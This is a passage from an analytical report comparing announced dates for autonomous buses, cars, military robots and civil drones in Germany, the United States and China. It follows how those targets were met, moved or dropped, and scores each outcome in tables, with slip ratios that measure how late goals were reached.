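Each company has ten buses in the project, called Alike, and all twenty still have safety drivers. The project began in October 2023 and was due to end in October 2026, but it will now run until the end of June 2027, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Its original budget was €52 million, half of it from the federal government. That comes to €2.6 million per bus, though the money also pays for a booking system and research.

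Other federal money is spread over many projects. Ministries paid out about €642 million for autonomous driving between 2016 and 2024. In its June 2026 reply, the government listed current programmes worth about €415 million, roughly half of it in a wider programme for vehicle technology. The main programme for public transport, worth €128 million, runs until December 2026, when regular operation was supposed to begin. The government also said it was not currently funding any test sites, although in 2024 it had listed 26 of them among its achievements.

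### How the German dates have fared

The table includes Damm's forecasts, because they are the only German figures for buses that anyone can check.

| Target or forecast | Date | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for driverless vehicles | By the end of the term in 2021 | Law in force since July 2021 | Met |
| Regular operation, often linked to the 2021 law | 2022 | Back in the 2024 strategy with a later year | Moved |
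| Ways to fund autonomous public transport | 2025 | Working group on model regions, no results by February 2026 | Met in name at best |
| Move from trials to regular operation | 2026 | Hamburg trial extended to June 2027, with safety drivers | Moved |
| Competitive services for public transport | 2027 | Pilots dependent on public money | Not yet due |
| World's largest connected operating area | 2028 | No published size or method of measurement | Not yet due |
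| Firm component of the transport system | 2030 | No published indicator | Not yet due |
| KBA forecast: approvals for autonomous buses | From 2026 | Hamburg's buses still in tests | Likely to move |
| KBA forecast: passengers in German cities | By 2027 | Selected passengers in Hamburg, with safety drivers | Met in name so far |
| KBA forecast: up to 10,000 autonomous buses | By 2030 | Twenty test buses in Hamburg | Not yet due |

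The 2026 target was the hardest to classify. In February the government still said it aimed to move faster from pilots to regular operation, but it no longer gave a year. Without a new date, nobody can say how late the government is or whether it has missed a revised deadline. The model regions have no date either. In November 2025 the Bavarian government told its parliament that the federal government had not yet specified them (Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 25.11.2025* (2025)).

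A foreign company may lead in Germany too. In September 2026 Waymo announced tests in Munich and a commercial public robotaxi service there toward the end of 2027. Hamburg, which had relied on its own shuttles for years, invited eight robotaxi providers to talks on 4 November, according to Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern*. If Waymo opens in Munich on time and one city's robotaxis count as regular operation, Germany will have reached its goal in about 37 months instead of 25, a slip ratio of about 1.5. This matches the ratio for the carts in Eiheiji and is just as generous, because the German government's own definition calls for a nationwide service.

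## Which dates did the United States set, and what became of them?

Congress set most of the US dates and wrote them into statutes, whereas Japanese ministries could revise their targets in the next roadmap and the German cabinet put its own in a strategy. Congress gave the Department of Transportation until 1997 to have an automated road or test track, the armed forces until 2015 to make a third of their ground combat vehicles uncrewed, and the Federal Aviation Administration until 30 September 2015 to bring civil drones into shared airspace. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install automatic train control and faced fines if they were late.

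The federal government seems to have set no date for self-driving cars on ordinary roads. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, set deadlines for the regulator's rules but no year by which cars would drive themselves, and it never became law. Manufacturers certify their own cars and individual states decide who may operate them, so Congress has no federal approval to which it could easily attach a date.

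| Federal date | Due | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated road or test track | 1997 | Demonstration on closed car-pool lanes in August 1997 | Met in name |
| Tested prototype of a national automated highway | 2002 | Transport department ended the funding | Dropped |
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | Long-range bombers still had crews | Dropped |
| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Army had cancelled its main programmes by 2011 | Dropped |
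| Civil drones in shared airspace | 30 September 2015 | General rule for small drones, within the pilot's sight, in August 2016 | Moved |
| Thousands of cheap autonomous military systems | August 2025 | Hundreds, according to press reports | Moved at best |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | 1 October 2027 | Pentagon is setting it up | Not yet due |

### An automated road by 1997

Congress set the first date in the *Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991*, which required the transport secretary to develop a prototype of an automated highway and vehicle, study how people would cope with it, and make sure that owners could fit the equipment to old cars as well as new ones. Either "the first fully automated roadway" or a test track had to be "in operation" by 1997, so a short private track would have met the deadline.

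The plan was for cars that drove themselves only on specially equipped lanes, which today would count as high automation in a narrow operational design domain. Supporters hoped for fewer crashes and more traffic in the same space. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an independent review that the transport department commissioned, describes computer models of the traffic gains. In these models, platoons of automated cars driving close behind one another could raise a motorway lane's capacity from about 2,200 vehicles an hour to as many as 11,000 if they had the lane to themselves. The models left out lorries and the entries and exits along the route, where a tightly packed lane would be hardest to manage.

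The department read the 1997 goal as a call for a public demonstration, and added a harder goal. It wanted one preferred design for the whole country, with a tested prototype, by 2002. In October 1994 it handed both tasks to a nine-member consortium led by General Motors. The other members included the defence company Lockheed Martin, the construction company Bechtel, California's transport department and Carnegie Mellon University. The government was to pay about $20 million a year for seven years, and the members at least a fifth of the total cost.

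Fifteen research teams studied automated highways in 1993 and 1994. In *The United States Department of Transportation Status Report on the Automated Highway*, Lay, McHale and Stevens (1996) told Congress that none of the teams had found a "show stopper" and that automation could let a lane carry two to three times as many vehicles. Congress had wanted the report by April 1995. The review committee later concluded that the early research teams had not looked hard enough at whether seven years was enough time to choose a design.

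### What San Diego showed

The demonstration took place in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of car-pool lanes on Interstate 15, separated from other traffic by concrete barriers. Eight Buick saloons drove in a platoon, steering by several thousand magnets set into the middle of the lanes. They sped up, slowed down, overtook and stopped together to avoid obstacles. Carnegie Mellon's cars and two buses from Houston's public transport authority relied on their own sensors instead. Two cars from Ohio State University followed a strip of radar-reflective tape. Toyota showed how warnings and adaptive cruise control could develop in stages into full automation.

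The organisers offered rides to the public. Barbara Boxer, a senator from California, told a television reporter that she felt as if she were at the Indy 500. LAist notes that her ride was half a mile on a closed course. Much of the equipment was already on sale, and one participant told Government Technology that the novelty was in how it was combined.

The San Diego demonstration showed that several different methods could steer a car, keep its distance and change lanes on a closed motorway, but it could show little about safety. The Transportation Research Board found that the organisers had designed the event to display the technology more than to assess it. The vehicles had covered thousands of miles in earlier testing, and the committee urged the department to have somebody examine those records. Even without a crash, those miles would have been far too few to show that the cars were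 safe.

The committee accepted that the demonstration fulfilled the mandate, and the wording of the act supports that reading. Still, "met in name" seems the better label, because a road "in operation" suggests one that people keep using, and no automated lane opened to traffic after the rides.

### Why the money stopped

In late 1996, while the consortium was still planning its demonstration, transport department officials began to doubt that it could settle on a fully automated system early. They preferred a new programme, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, for collision warnings and other aids that drivers could buy within a decade, and told the consortium so in spring 1997. The 1991 act expired that autumn, Congress extended it only temporarily, and research money ran short. In December 1997 the department announced that it would withdraw its support.

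The committee agreed with that decision, mainly because it thought the seven-year task had never been achievable. In the consortium's own models, mixing automated cars with manual traffic brought little or no gain in capacity or safety, which pointed to separate lanes. State officials replied that separate lanes would be expensive and politically difficult. Carmakers and insurers worried about who would pay after a crash, and environmentalists worried about the extra traffic. More engineers wouldn't have settled these disputes, because none of them was about engineering. At a workshop in Minneapolis in September 1996, the consortium wanted help choosing between designs, but the participants were more interested in discussing whether automated highways were worth having.

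The government had also asked the consortium both to evaluate automated highways and to promote them, and the two jobs conflicted. Models favoured separate lanes, but officials didn't want to build them, so the consortium kept the mixed-traffic design on its list. It also reported that land-use experts at a workshop had concluded that automated highways would have minimal effects on land use, but the committee could find no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report.

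The 1997 date made matters worse. The demonstration took about 15 percent of the consortium's spending over three years, when federal money was arriving late or not at all, and the committee found that it drew attention away from the technical and social questions. Research on drivers also suffered, although Congress had specifically asked for it. Honeywell did most of a separate three-year study of drivers before the consortium began work, and its results were hard to apply once the designs had changed. Even so, the date probably did not cause the programme to fail. The committee doubted that the consortium could have chosen a national design by 2002 even in better circumstances, and without the date Congress might never have paid for the demonstration.

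LAist notes that lane-departure warning and adaptive cruise control appeared in ordinary cars after the plan ended. The list of functions in *Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration*, from Carnegie Mellon, begins with camera-based road following and lane-departure warning. In ordinary cars, these features assist a driver who stays in charge, which is the slower route the department had chosen in 1997.

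### A third of the combat vehicles by 2015

Three years after the department gave up on automated highways, Congress set a larger goal for the armed forces. According to Navy engineer Robin Laird's *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition* (2009), Section 220 of the *Fiscal Year 2001 National Defense Authorization Act* (2000) called for a third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force" to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015.

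The Senate's version of the goal, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA later quoted, referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank that a soldier steered by radio would have counted even though it wasn't autonomous. The two goals came with no penalty or budget, and it isn't clear how seriously anyone took the figure. John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had championed it, but in *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a military.com columnist wrote that nobody had expected it to literally come true.

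In a 2006 law, Congress required a report on the Pentagon's ground robots, including an assessment of progress toward the 2015 goal. The Pentagon's office for ground robotics submitted a 58-page report that October. Congress then told the Pentagon to adopt a policy of preferring unmanned systems, under which anyone starting a new programme with a human crew would have to certify that an unmanned system could not do the job.

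According to Laird, the Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems in fiscal 2010, 93 percent of it for aircraft. That left roughly $280 million for land and sea systems. Thousands of small robots reached Iraq, where soldiers used them to inspect and dispose of bombs. They saved lives, but they were not combat vehicles like tanks or armoured carriers.

### The Army's robot programmes

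The Army's best chance of reaching the goal was Future Combat Systems, a programme that began in 2003 to replace much of its equipment with a family of crewed and unmanned vehicles on one network. *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, describes what happened to the robotic part. The navigation system was a set of sensors, processors and software with which a vehicle could follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier. The Army planned it for as many as 13 types of vehicle, nine crewed and four unmanned. About a third of the types would therefore have been unmanned, but the share of actual vehicles would have depended on how many of each type the Army bought and how many old tanks it kept.

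The Army cut the programme back in stages. It postponed a heavy armed robot in 2007. In 2009 it cancelled the nine crewed vehicles and two robots, one for carrying supplies and one for clearing mines. In 2010 it replaced the last robot with a new multi-purpose vehicle, intended partly for countering roadside bombs. It cancelled that vehicle and the navigation system in 2011, four years before the goal was due.

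By then the contractor, General Dynamics Robotic Systems, had finished about 90 percent of the system's hardware and 75 percent of its software. These figures overstate its progress because much of the missing software was for the hardest tasks, driving at higher speeds and following a soldier safely. The company had shown the system on nine vehicles, none of them from Future Combat Systems because those weren't available. The vehicles had avoided obstacles and followed a leader at moderate speeds, but not at the speeds the Army required. The system had not gone through independent operational testing.

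Among the reasons GAO reported for the cancellation was a comparison by a team of robotics experts convened by the Army. The team compared the system with six others, including Google's driverless car and two Marine Corps vehicles, and found that it offered nothing unique in basic navigation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experts had ten days, ran no field trials and did not use test reports. They also noted that the Army's system could drive off-road, while the commercial ones had driven almost entirely on paved roads. Their measures left out some of the expensive features that the Army had ordered, such as protection against electromagnetic interference and the ability to drive backwards as fast as forwards. The contractor had orders to keep building to those requirements even after the Army cancelled the programme they came from.

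The second reason matters more. The Pentagon normally starts a formal programme only after a senior body has validated the military need for it, and after Future Combat Systems ended there was no validated need for an autonomous ground vehicle. The Army tried to establish one for the multi-purpose vehicle and failed, partly because its users' priorities kept changing. Commanders in the field had urgently asked for robots to deal with roadside bombs, but those requests ranked too low against others, partly because the bomb-detecting sensors were immature. Congress had thus set the share of vehicles that should be unmanned before the Army agreed on what they were for. Cancelling also freed about $2.5 billion over five years for other Army plans.

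As the deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, conceded that the Army would fall well short of the target. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, Shyu called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. The Army found unmanned ground vehicles useful for particular jobs, such as neutralising bombs.

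No new date replaced 2015, so the goal counts as dropped. By 2020 the Army's chief of staff was telling senators that the service was "aggressively pursuing" unmanned ground vehicles to work alongside crewed ones, without promising a share of the fleet. That year the news site FedScoop described the old target as 30 percent of all Army vehicles, which would have included supply trucks. It also quoted Shawn McKay, a researcher at the think tank RAND, who said that people still had to monitor the driving and take over when the system could not cope.

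The aircraft goal for 2010 faded in much the same way. By that year, the armed forces were flying large numbers of drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly for surveillance and sometimes for strikes, but all their long-range bombers still had crews.

### The desert races

The most important result of the 2015 goal may be a race between driverless vehicles that nobody had planned when the goal was set. In 2002 Congress allowed defence agencies to offer cash prizes for achievements in science and engineering, and DARPA used this power to hold the race. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* gives the 2015 goal as one reason for choosing ground vehicles as the subject.

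No vehicle finished the first race, held on 13 March 2004 on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little more than seven miles. DARPA kept its $1 million prize, doubled it and held a second race less than 19 months later, on 8 October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University's car won.

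Some competitors in the races went on to build civilian cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later led Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. The Google car that the Army's experts compared with their own navigation system in 2011 therefore came partly from a contest based on the Army's own goal.

The 2015 date does not deserve credit for all of this. The law on prizes supplied the money, and the entrants wanted to win a race, regardless of the share of robots in the Army. The races also had dates, but DARPA had promised only to hold them, not that any vehicle would finish. When every vehicle failed to finish in 2004, officials did not have to explain a broken promise or present the best result, seven miles, as a success.

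### Drones in shared airspace by September 2015

In the aviation act of February 2012, Congress ordered the transport secretary to integrate civil drones safely into the national airspace "as soon as practicable, but not later than September 30, 2015". This was a duty, unlike the goals in the two earlier cases, although the act contained no penalty for missing the date. The technical problem was also different, because most civil drones had a pilot on the ground. Their ability to fly themselves mattered less than their ability to avoid other aircraft, keep their radio link and come down safely if they lost it.

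The intermediate steps were late from the start. The act required a comprehensive plan within 270 days, by November 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published it a year late. The agency chose six test sites at the end of 2013. In June 2014 the transport department's inspector general warned that unresolved safety and privacy questions would prevent the FAA from meeting the September 2015 date. The FAA proposed a rule for small drones in February 2015, which left about seven months for public comments and a final text.

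On 30 September 2015, no general rule for commercial drones was in force. A company that wanted to film a building or inspect a power line needed an individual exemption. A section of the 2012 act allowed the department to clear low-risk flights before the full rules were ready, and the FAA had granted more than a thousand exemptions by then. Hobbyists could fly under a separate provision, and public bodies such as police forces applied for their own certificates. The exemptions were arguably a partial form of integration, but the airspace was not yet open to commercial drones in general.

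The general rule, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone of under 55 pounds for business, by day, within sight and normally no higher than 400 feet. The goal had taken about 54 months instead of 43, a slip ratio of about 1.25. That is lower than the ratios of 1.5 for Eiheiji and, if Waymo keeps to its plans, Munich. All three ratios are generous, this one because it is based on treating a rule for small drones flown within sight of their pilots as the integration of civil drones in general.

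The harder part is flight beyond the pilot's sight, which parcel delivery and long pipeline inspections require. Operators could get permission for it case by case, and some delivery companies did. Congress set new dates in the aviation act of 2024, requiring the FAA to propose a general rule by September 2024 and issue the final one within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal, Part 108, came in August 2025, eleven months late and almost ten years after the original date for integration. Under it, operators would hold a standing permit or certificate for drones of up to 1,320 pounds that largely fly themselves, with a person supervising.

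Under a strict reading of the 2012 act, the date has moved. The goal has also moved closer to the usual meaning of autonomy, because a drone that its operator can't see has to detect other aircraft by itself or rely on a service that does.

### Thousands of drones by August 2025

Pentagon officials set the department's most recent dates without a statute. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks announced an initiative called Replicator, under which thousands of cheap autonomous systems were due by August 2025. She set a quantity and a date that outsiders could in principle check, which the German government did not do for its operating area. Checking was difficult in practice because the Pentagon kept many of the details secret.

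During 2024, officials repeatedly said that the initiative was on track. Press reports in the autumn of 2025 said that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline. If they are right, its target was several times larger than the number it delivered. Officials also used "autonomous" for systems with widely varying degrees of autonomy. The first purchase they named, the Switchblade 600, is an explosive drone that flies to an area and circles there, but a human operator chooses the target.

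Replicator is harder to classify than section 220. The Pentagon passed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and kept buying drones, so the promised thousands may well have arrived later, in which case the date moved. But buying them under another programme for another purpose would not really keep Hicks's promise, and nobody set a new date for it. It seems fair to classify the date as moved at best.

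*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) reported a memo of 30 November under which a new command uniting the military's drone efforts should begin operating by 1 October 2027, the first day of the next fiscal year. The memo is not strictly a dated commitment, because the government has not made the promise in public. The Pentagon also has far more control over this target than over a share of combat vehicles, because it can appoint a commander, transfer staff and open a headquarters on the day, whether or not any new drones are ready.

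## What did China promise, and how did its dates move?

China's central government has set dates for self-driving cars in at least four national plans since 2017. Like their Japanese counterparts, Chinese ministries usually changed a date by issuing a new plan that didn't mention the old one. Journalists gave two conflicting accounts of the best-known revision, which came in February 2020.

### A draft and its revision

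On 5 January 2018 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a draft strategy for smart cars. Public comments were due by 20 January, according to *NDRC Releases Intelligent Vehicle Innovation and Development Strategy* by USITO, an American technology trade group. In *Smart car target set at 50% of new sales by 2020*, Li (2018) called the strategy one of the most ambitious plans in the world. Eleven departments issued the final version in February 2020, ten months before the draft's first deadline. Until then, the departments had each made their own policies on automated driving, according to NEDO, a Japanese public research agency.

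Dou (2020), in *China Lowers Goal to 'Eyes Off' Driverless Cars by 2025*, reported that China had lowered its 2025 goal from Level 4 to Level 3. TechNode described the change as a delay, reporting that the government had postponed mass production of Level 3 cars from 2020 to 2025.

The Chinese texts support neither account fully. A 2018 summary from East China Jiaotong University gives the draft's targets in the loose terms "medium- and high-level" (中高级别) and "high-level" (高级别), without numbered levels. The final strategy, *智能汽车创新发展战略* (2020), uses the standard Chinese terms for Level 3 (有条件自动驾驶, conditional automation) and Level 4 (高度自动驾驶, high automation).

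| Subject | Draft, January 2018 | Final strategy, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smart cars | Half of new cars by 2020, nearly all by 2025 | No figure |
| Medium-level cars | "Medium- and high-level" cars on the market by 2020 | Level 3 cars produced at scale by 2025 |
| High-level cars | "High-level" cars in large-scale use by 2025 | Level 4 cars on the market in specific environments by 2025 |
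| Wireless links between cars and roads | 90 percent of large cities and motorways by 2020 | "Regional coverage" by 2025 |
| Precise satellite positioning | Full coverage by 2020 | Full coverage by 2025 |
| China as a leading smart-car nation | By 2035 | Gradually, between 2035 and 2050 |

Dou was right that the government had lowered its goal for 2025, if "high-level" meant Level 4. But the ministries kept Level 4 in the strategy, limited to specific environments, and added a separate goal for Level 3. Xinhua's *China aims to scale production of conditional automated vehicles by 2025* (2020) gave both goals the day the strategy was published, although it described Level 4 cars as possibly needing a driver to intervene, which is closer to Level 3.

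TechNode's version is harder to defend because the draft gave no date for mass-producing Level 3 cars. Its closest promise was to have medium- and high-level cars "on the market" by 2020, which a single model on sale could have met. If "medium-level" meant Level 3, the ministries postponed the date by five years and also made the goal harder, from cars on the market to production at scale.

The government had abandoned the goal of making half of new cars smart by 2020, as TechNode reported. *China Plans to Mass Produce Driverless Cars by 2025* (Ding, 2020) also called the strategy a downgrade from that goal. The target was the draft's most widely reported number, and the government didn't replace it. The final text doesn't mention the draft or explain the changes. Reporters and analysts attributed them to technical difficulties, crashes and slow progress with connected cars.

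The clearest postponement is in the satellite positioning row, where the goal is worded almost identically but the date is five years later.

A consultation draft is a weak commitment because it is still open to objections, and a government that changes a date before adopting the draft hasn't strictly broken a promise. Readers of the news in 2018 would not have noticed the difference between a draft and a promise, though, since Li's article opens with what "China expects" by 2020.

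### What counted as a smart car

It's also unclear how close China came to the draft's goal, because that depends on what "smart" meant. Li took it to cover cars with partly or fully autonomous functions, which would include Level 2. Huang's *新能源汽车驶向智能未来* (2026) reports that 16.2 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 driver assistance in 2020, so by that definition China got about a third of the way to the goal.

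The final strategy defined a smart car as one with automated driving functions. Chinese officials now distinguish "combined driver assistance", their term for Level 2, from "automated driving", which starts at Level 3. By that standard, almost no new car in 2020 met the strategy's definition.

Even the generous reading gives a long delay. *汽车向智能移动空间演进* (Wu, 2025) reports that Level 2 cars made up 62.58 percent of new passenger car sales from January to July 2025. The share had therefore passed half by July 2025 at the latest, about 90 months after the draft. The NDRC had allowed 36 months, so the slip ratio is at most 2.5. The share may have passed half well before July 2025, which would make the ratio lower.

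### Ministries and engineers

Chinese plans for automated driving come from bodies with different powers, though news reports often attribute them all to "China". The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks above the ministries. Its plan for electric cars, which NEDO translated as *新エネルギー自動車産業発展計画（2021～2035年）* (2020), aimed for commercial use of Level 4 vehicles in limited areas by 2025 and large-scale use by 2035.

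The smart-car strategy ranks lower because ministries issued it, but those ministries control much of what a carmaker needs, including approval of new models, technical standards and research money. Local governments also write plans to carry out national strategies. Shanghai's 2022 plan, *上海市加快智能网联汽车创新发展实施方案*, opens by citing the smart-car strategy as its basis. But the strategy has no penalty for a missed date, and its targets appear under the heading "strategic vision".

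The China Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association, has published three editions of the *Technology Roadmap for Energy-Saving and New Energy Vehicles*, in 2016, 2020 and 2025, with guidance from the industry ministry (MIIT). The roadmap gives the society's estimate of what the industry could achieve and by when. The society can't approve cars or order provinces to build anything, and carmakers don't have to follow the roadmap.

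The roadmap's figures are therefore closer to the expected launch dates that Japan's transport ministry published in 2017 than to a promise by the Chinese state. The Chinese ministry's involvement gives them some official weight, so it is reasonable to check them, but the government could disown a missed figure in the roadmap more easily than one in its own strategy.

Departments don't always agree. In December 2019, two months before the strategy appeared, MIIT published a draft in which 30 percent of cars sold in 2025 would be "intelligent connected vehicles". Abacus' *China wants 30% of car sales to be autonomous vehicles by 2025* noted that the lowest level in that draft could cover something as basic as adaptive cruise control. The target might therefore have been met by cars with only that feature, although the headline called them autonomous.

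### Two levels, one percentage

The second roadmap, published in October 2020, set a target for Level 2 and Level 3 cars together to make up more than half of sales by 2025. Level 4 vehicles would also reach the market by then, starting in limited areas.

Driver assistance spread faster than the engineers had expected. Huang reports that 64.9 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 in 2025, up from 16.2 percent five years earlier. The roadmap covered all vehicle sales, and including lorries and buses would lower Huang's figure somewhat. The share of passenger cars rose above 70 percent in the first half of 2026.

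Hardly any of these cars had Level 3, so the combined share in 2025 was barely above the 64.9 percent for Level 2. Because Level 2 alone had passed the 50 percent target, carmakers would have met it even if Level 3 had remained illegal. Fitting cameras and lane-keeping software to a family car was a much cheaper way to raise the total than proving that a system could drive while its user looked away.

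A separate minimum for Level 3 would have shown the difference. Wu's figures imply sales of about 21 million passenger cars a year, so even a 1 percent minimum would have meant roughly 200,000 Level 3 cars a year.

Combining the levels was reasonable because the cars share many of the same sensors and computers, and nobody in 2020 could know when the authorities would permit Level 3. The combined figure was useful if the engineers mainly wanted to forecast equipment sales. But it hides the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, which matters most to the public because drivers who misjudge it can die. The fatal crash of a Xiaomi car using driver assistance in March 2025 reminded the Chinese public of this danger.

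Chinese plans combined automation levels even before the 2020 roadmap. *China takes road to global auto power* (Li, 2017) reported that a plan of April 2017 called for half of new cars to have some driving assistance or low-level automation (Levels 1 to 3) by 2020. For 2025, the plan set targets of 80 percent for Levels 1 to 3 and 25 percent for Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 cars alone exceeded the 25 percent target by a wide margin. Shanghai's plan for 2025 also combined Levels 2 and 3, but as a share of the cars produced in the city's factories.

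### Three number plates

The ministries' own goal for Level 3 was much harder to meet because it covered Level 3 alone. In November 2023 MIIT and three other ministries opened a pilot programme that let carmakers apply to put Level 3 and 4 vehicles on public roads, and in June 2024 they chose nine groups of companies. In its September 2025 plan for steady growth in the car industry, *汽车行业稳增长工作方案（2025—2026年）*, the government said it would approve Level 3 models subject to conditions.

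On 15 December 2025, 16 days before the deadline, MIIT approved the first two models. Changan's saloon is limited to 50 km/h in single-lane traffic jams on named roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox, a brand of the Beijing carmaker BAIC, is limited to 80 km/h on named roads in Beijing. The permits assigned the cars to companies linked to the two makers, so private buyers couldn't order one. Beijing issued three Level 3 number plates in its first batch.

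These conditions are strict but understandable for a first permit. A car moving slowly in a queue can do less harm if it makes a mistake, and a fixed list of roads lets engineers check every junction and tunnel. Other permits followed, such as the one that lets BYD test at 120 km/h. But a handful of cars is not production at scale. Honda nominally met Japan's target in 2021 by offering 100 Level 3 cars for lease, and Beijing's first batch was about 3 percent as large.

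The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Intelligent connected NEVs set to boost China's auto industry upgrade* (2026) that Level 3 had moved beyond closed-road testing into commercial application. A week earlier, Guo Shougang, the MIIT official in charge of the car industry, had said only that innovation and testing of Levels 3 and 4 were speeding up, according to National Business Daily's *自动驾驶迎机遇期* (2026). Guo also promised to extend the pilots carefully to motorway driving, automated parking and deliveries.

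The evidence favours Guo's description. An industry study by 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) said that Level 3 had completed its first pilot approvals, whereas Level 2 was spreading rapidly. Changan and the engineers' society supported the study, and both would have had reason to present Level 3 as further along. Industry observers quoted in Jiefang Daily's *智能网联新能源汽车"路线图"划定* (2026) said that commercial use of Level 3 still required progress on regulation, liability and real-world testing.

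The Level 3 date has therefore moved. The ministries now expect large-scale use of cars with automated driving functions by 2030. If that includes Level 3 and happens at the end of 2030, the goal will have taken 130 months instead of 70, a slip ratio of about 1.9.

### Level 4 in limited places

China did better with the strategy's goal that seemed harder, which was to have Level 4 vehicles on the market in specific environments by 2025. By then, driverless robotaxis were carrying paying passengers in parts of several Chinese cities. Wu cites the robotaxis in Yizhuang, a district in southern Beijing, as Level 4 vehicles in commercial operation.

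It is fair to say that China met this target. The ministries had asked for vehicles on the market in specific environments, and a paid robotaxi service in one district fits that description. The target was easy to meet because they didn't specify a number of cities, vehicles or trips. 赵 and colleagues still describe Level 4 operations as regular pilots, and write that leading companies are only gradually making a profit per vehicle in some places. A stoppage of robotaxis in Wuhan also showed that the service could fail in ways that an ordinary taxi fleet doesn't.

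Level 4 may have come first because operators can choose their roads, which is also why the Japanese government turned from private cars to services on fixed routes. A robotaxi company can also send staff when a car gets stuck, whereas the maker of a Level 3 car has to rely on an inattentive driver to take over in time.

### The engineers' new figures

The third edition of the roadmap appeared on 22 October 2025, shortly before the old one fell due. The engineers expect every new passenger car to have Level 2 or higher by 2030. They expect annual sales of Level 4 vehicles for commercial operation to reach the hundred thousands in 2030 and the millions in 2035. By 2040, they expect Level 4 to be standard in new connected cars and Level 5 cars to begin to reach the market.

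"Commercial" translates 营运车辆, which means vehicles that earn money by carrying people or goods, so robotaxis should count along with lorries. The numbers are orders of magnitude, so sales of either 100,000 or 900,000 would fit the first one.

The new figure for 2030 looks much lower than the old one. The 2020 edition had Level 4 reaching 20 percent of vehicle sales by 2030. China's carmakers sold 34.4 million vehicles in 2025, and a fifth of that is almost seven million a year. Sales in the hundred thousands would be at most about a seventh of that. The comparison isn't exact because the new figure excludes private Level 4 cars, for which Wu reports no 2030 number. But private cars seem unlikely to make up the difference, since even Level 3 cars were not yet on sale to private buyers.

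### The ministries' plan for 2030

The newest national plan is dated 9 September 2026 and comes from nine departments led by MIIT. AsiaOne's *China targets mass deployment of self-driving vehicles by 2030* (2026) reports that the ministry unveiled it the next day. The accompanying notice, *智能网联新能源汽车产业发展"十五五"规划* (2026), tells provincial authorities to implement the plan in light of local conditions, an instruction the engineers could not give with their roadmap.

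The ministries set three targets for automated driving by 2030:

- Cars with automated driving functions will be in large-scale use.
- Motorways, urban expressways and some urban roads will have highly automated driving (Level 4).
- Cars with automated driving systems will be much safer than human drivers.

The target for large-scale use has the same weakness as the 2020 roadmap. "Automated driving functions" can mean Level 3 or Level 4, so a million cars that drive themselves only in traffic jams would satisfy it. The target also gives no figure for "large-scale", although the same plan sets numbers for electric cars (70 percent of new passenger cars) and fuel consumption. The Level 4 target names the level and the roads but not how many vehicles will use them.

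Some English reports blur the target further. AsiaOne refers to "automated driving" on these roads, without "highly", while Xinhua replaces "some urban roads" with "other urban roads", which sounds like most of a city. China Daily's *China sets 2030 targets for smart, connected NEVs* (2026) keeps both qualifications. The Chinese wording is a better basis for checking the outcome in 2030.

The safety target is the most demanding and the hardest to check. National Business Daily gives the wording as safety that "greatly exceeds" that of human drivers (大幅超过人类驾驶员). Huang's account of Guo's explanation is weaker. It says the safety of these cars greatly improves and doesn't mention human drivers. A carmaker could meet that version by greatly improving its own system and still have a worse record than a careful human driver.

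To test the stronger version, officials would have to choose which drivers, roads and crashes to compare. If human drivers cause one injury crash per million kilometres on those roads, and "greatly exceeds" means at most half that rate, a fleet would need to drive about six million kilometres without an injury crash to show this with 95 percent confidence. Three cars, each driving 50,000 km a year, would take 40 years. Only a much larger fleet could produce the evidence by 2030, so the ministries need large-scale use partly to find out whether the cars are safe enough for large-scale use.

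China's planners seem aware of the problem. The plan calls for "active and prudent" expansion of automated driving, according to Jiefang Daily, and Zhitong Finance (2026) reported that new systems will have to meet the mandatory national standard from July 2027. Deploying in stages, from slow traffic on listed roads to motorways, lets regulators collect evidence at each step. The 2030 date leaves three and a half years for those stages after the standard takes effect.

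Companies disagree about whether that is enough time. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car technology business Yinwang, expects large-scale commercial use of Level 3 in 2027 and commercial robotaxis in certain cities in 2028, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Cao Xudong, chief executive of the driving software developer Momenta, predicted in October 2025 that Levels 3 and 4 could spread rapidly after 2030, China Daily reported. Cao's later date is more striking because both companies sell such systems and have reasons to sound confident.

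### How the Chinese dates have fared

The table separates targets in state documents from the engineers' figures. Only the former are commitments by the government.

| Source and target | Date | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft strategy: half of new cars smart | 2020 | Level 2 at 16.2 percent in 2020; no share in the final strategy | Dropped |
| Draft strategy: medium- and high-level cars on the market | 2020 | Final strategy set 2025 for Level 3 at scale | Moved |
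| Draft strategy: high-level cars in large-scale use | 2025 | Final strategy limited Level 4 to specific environments | Lowered |
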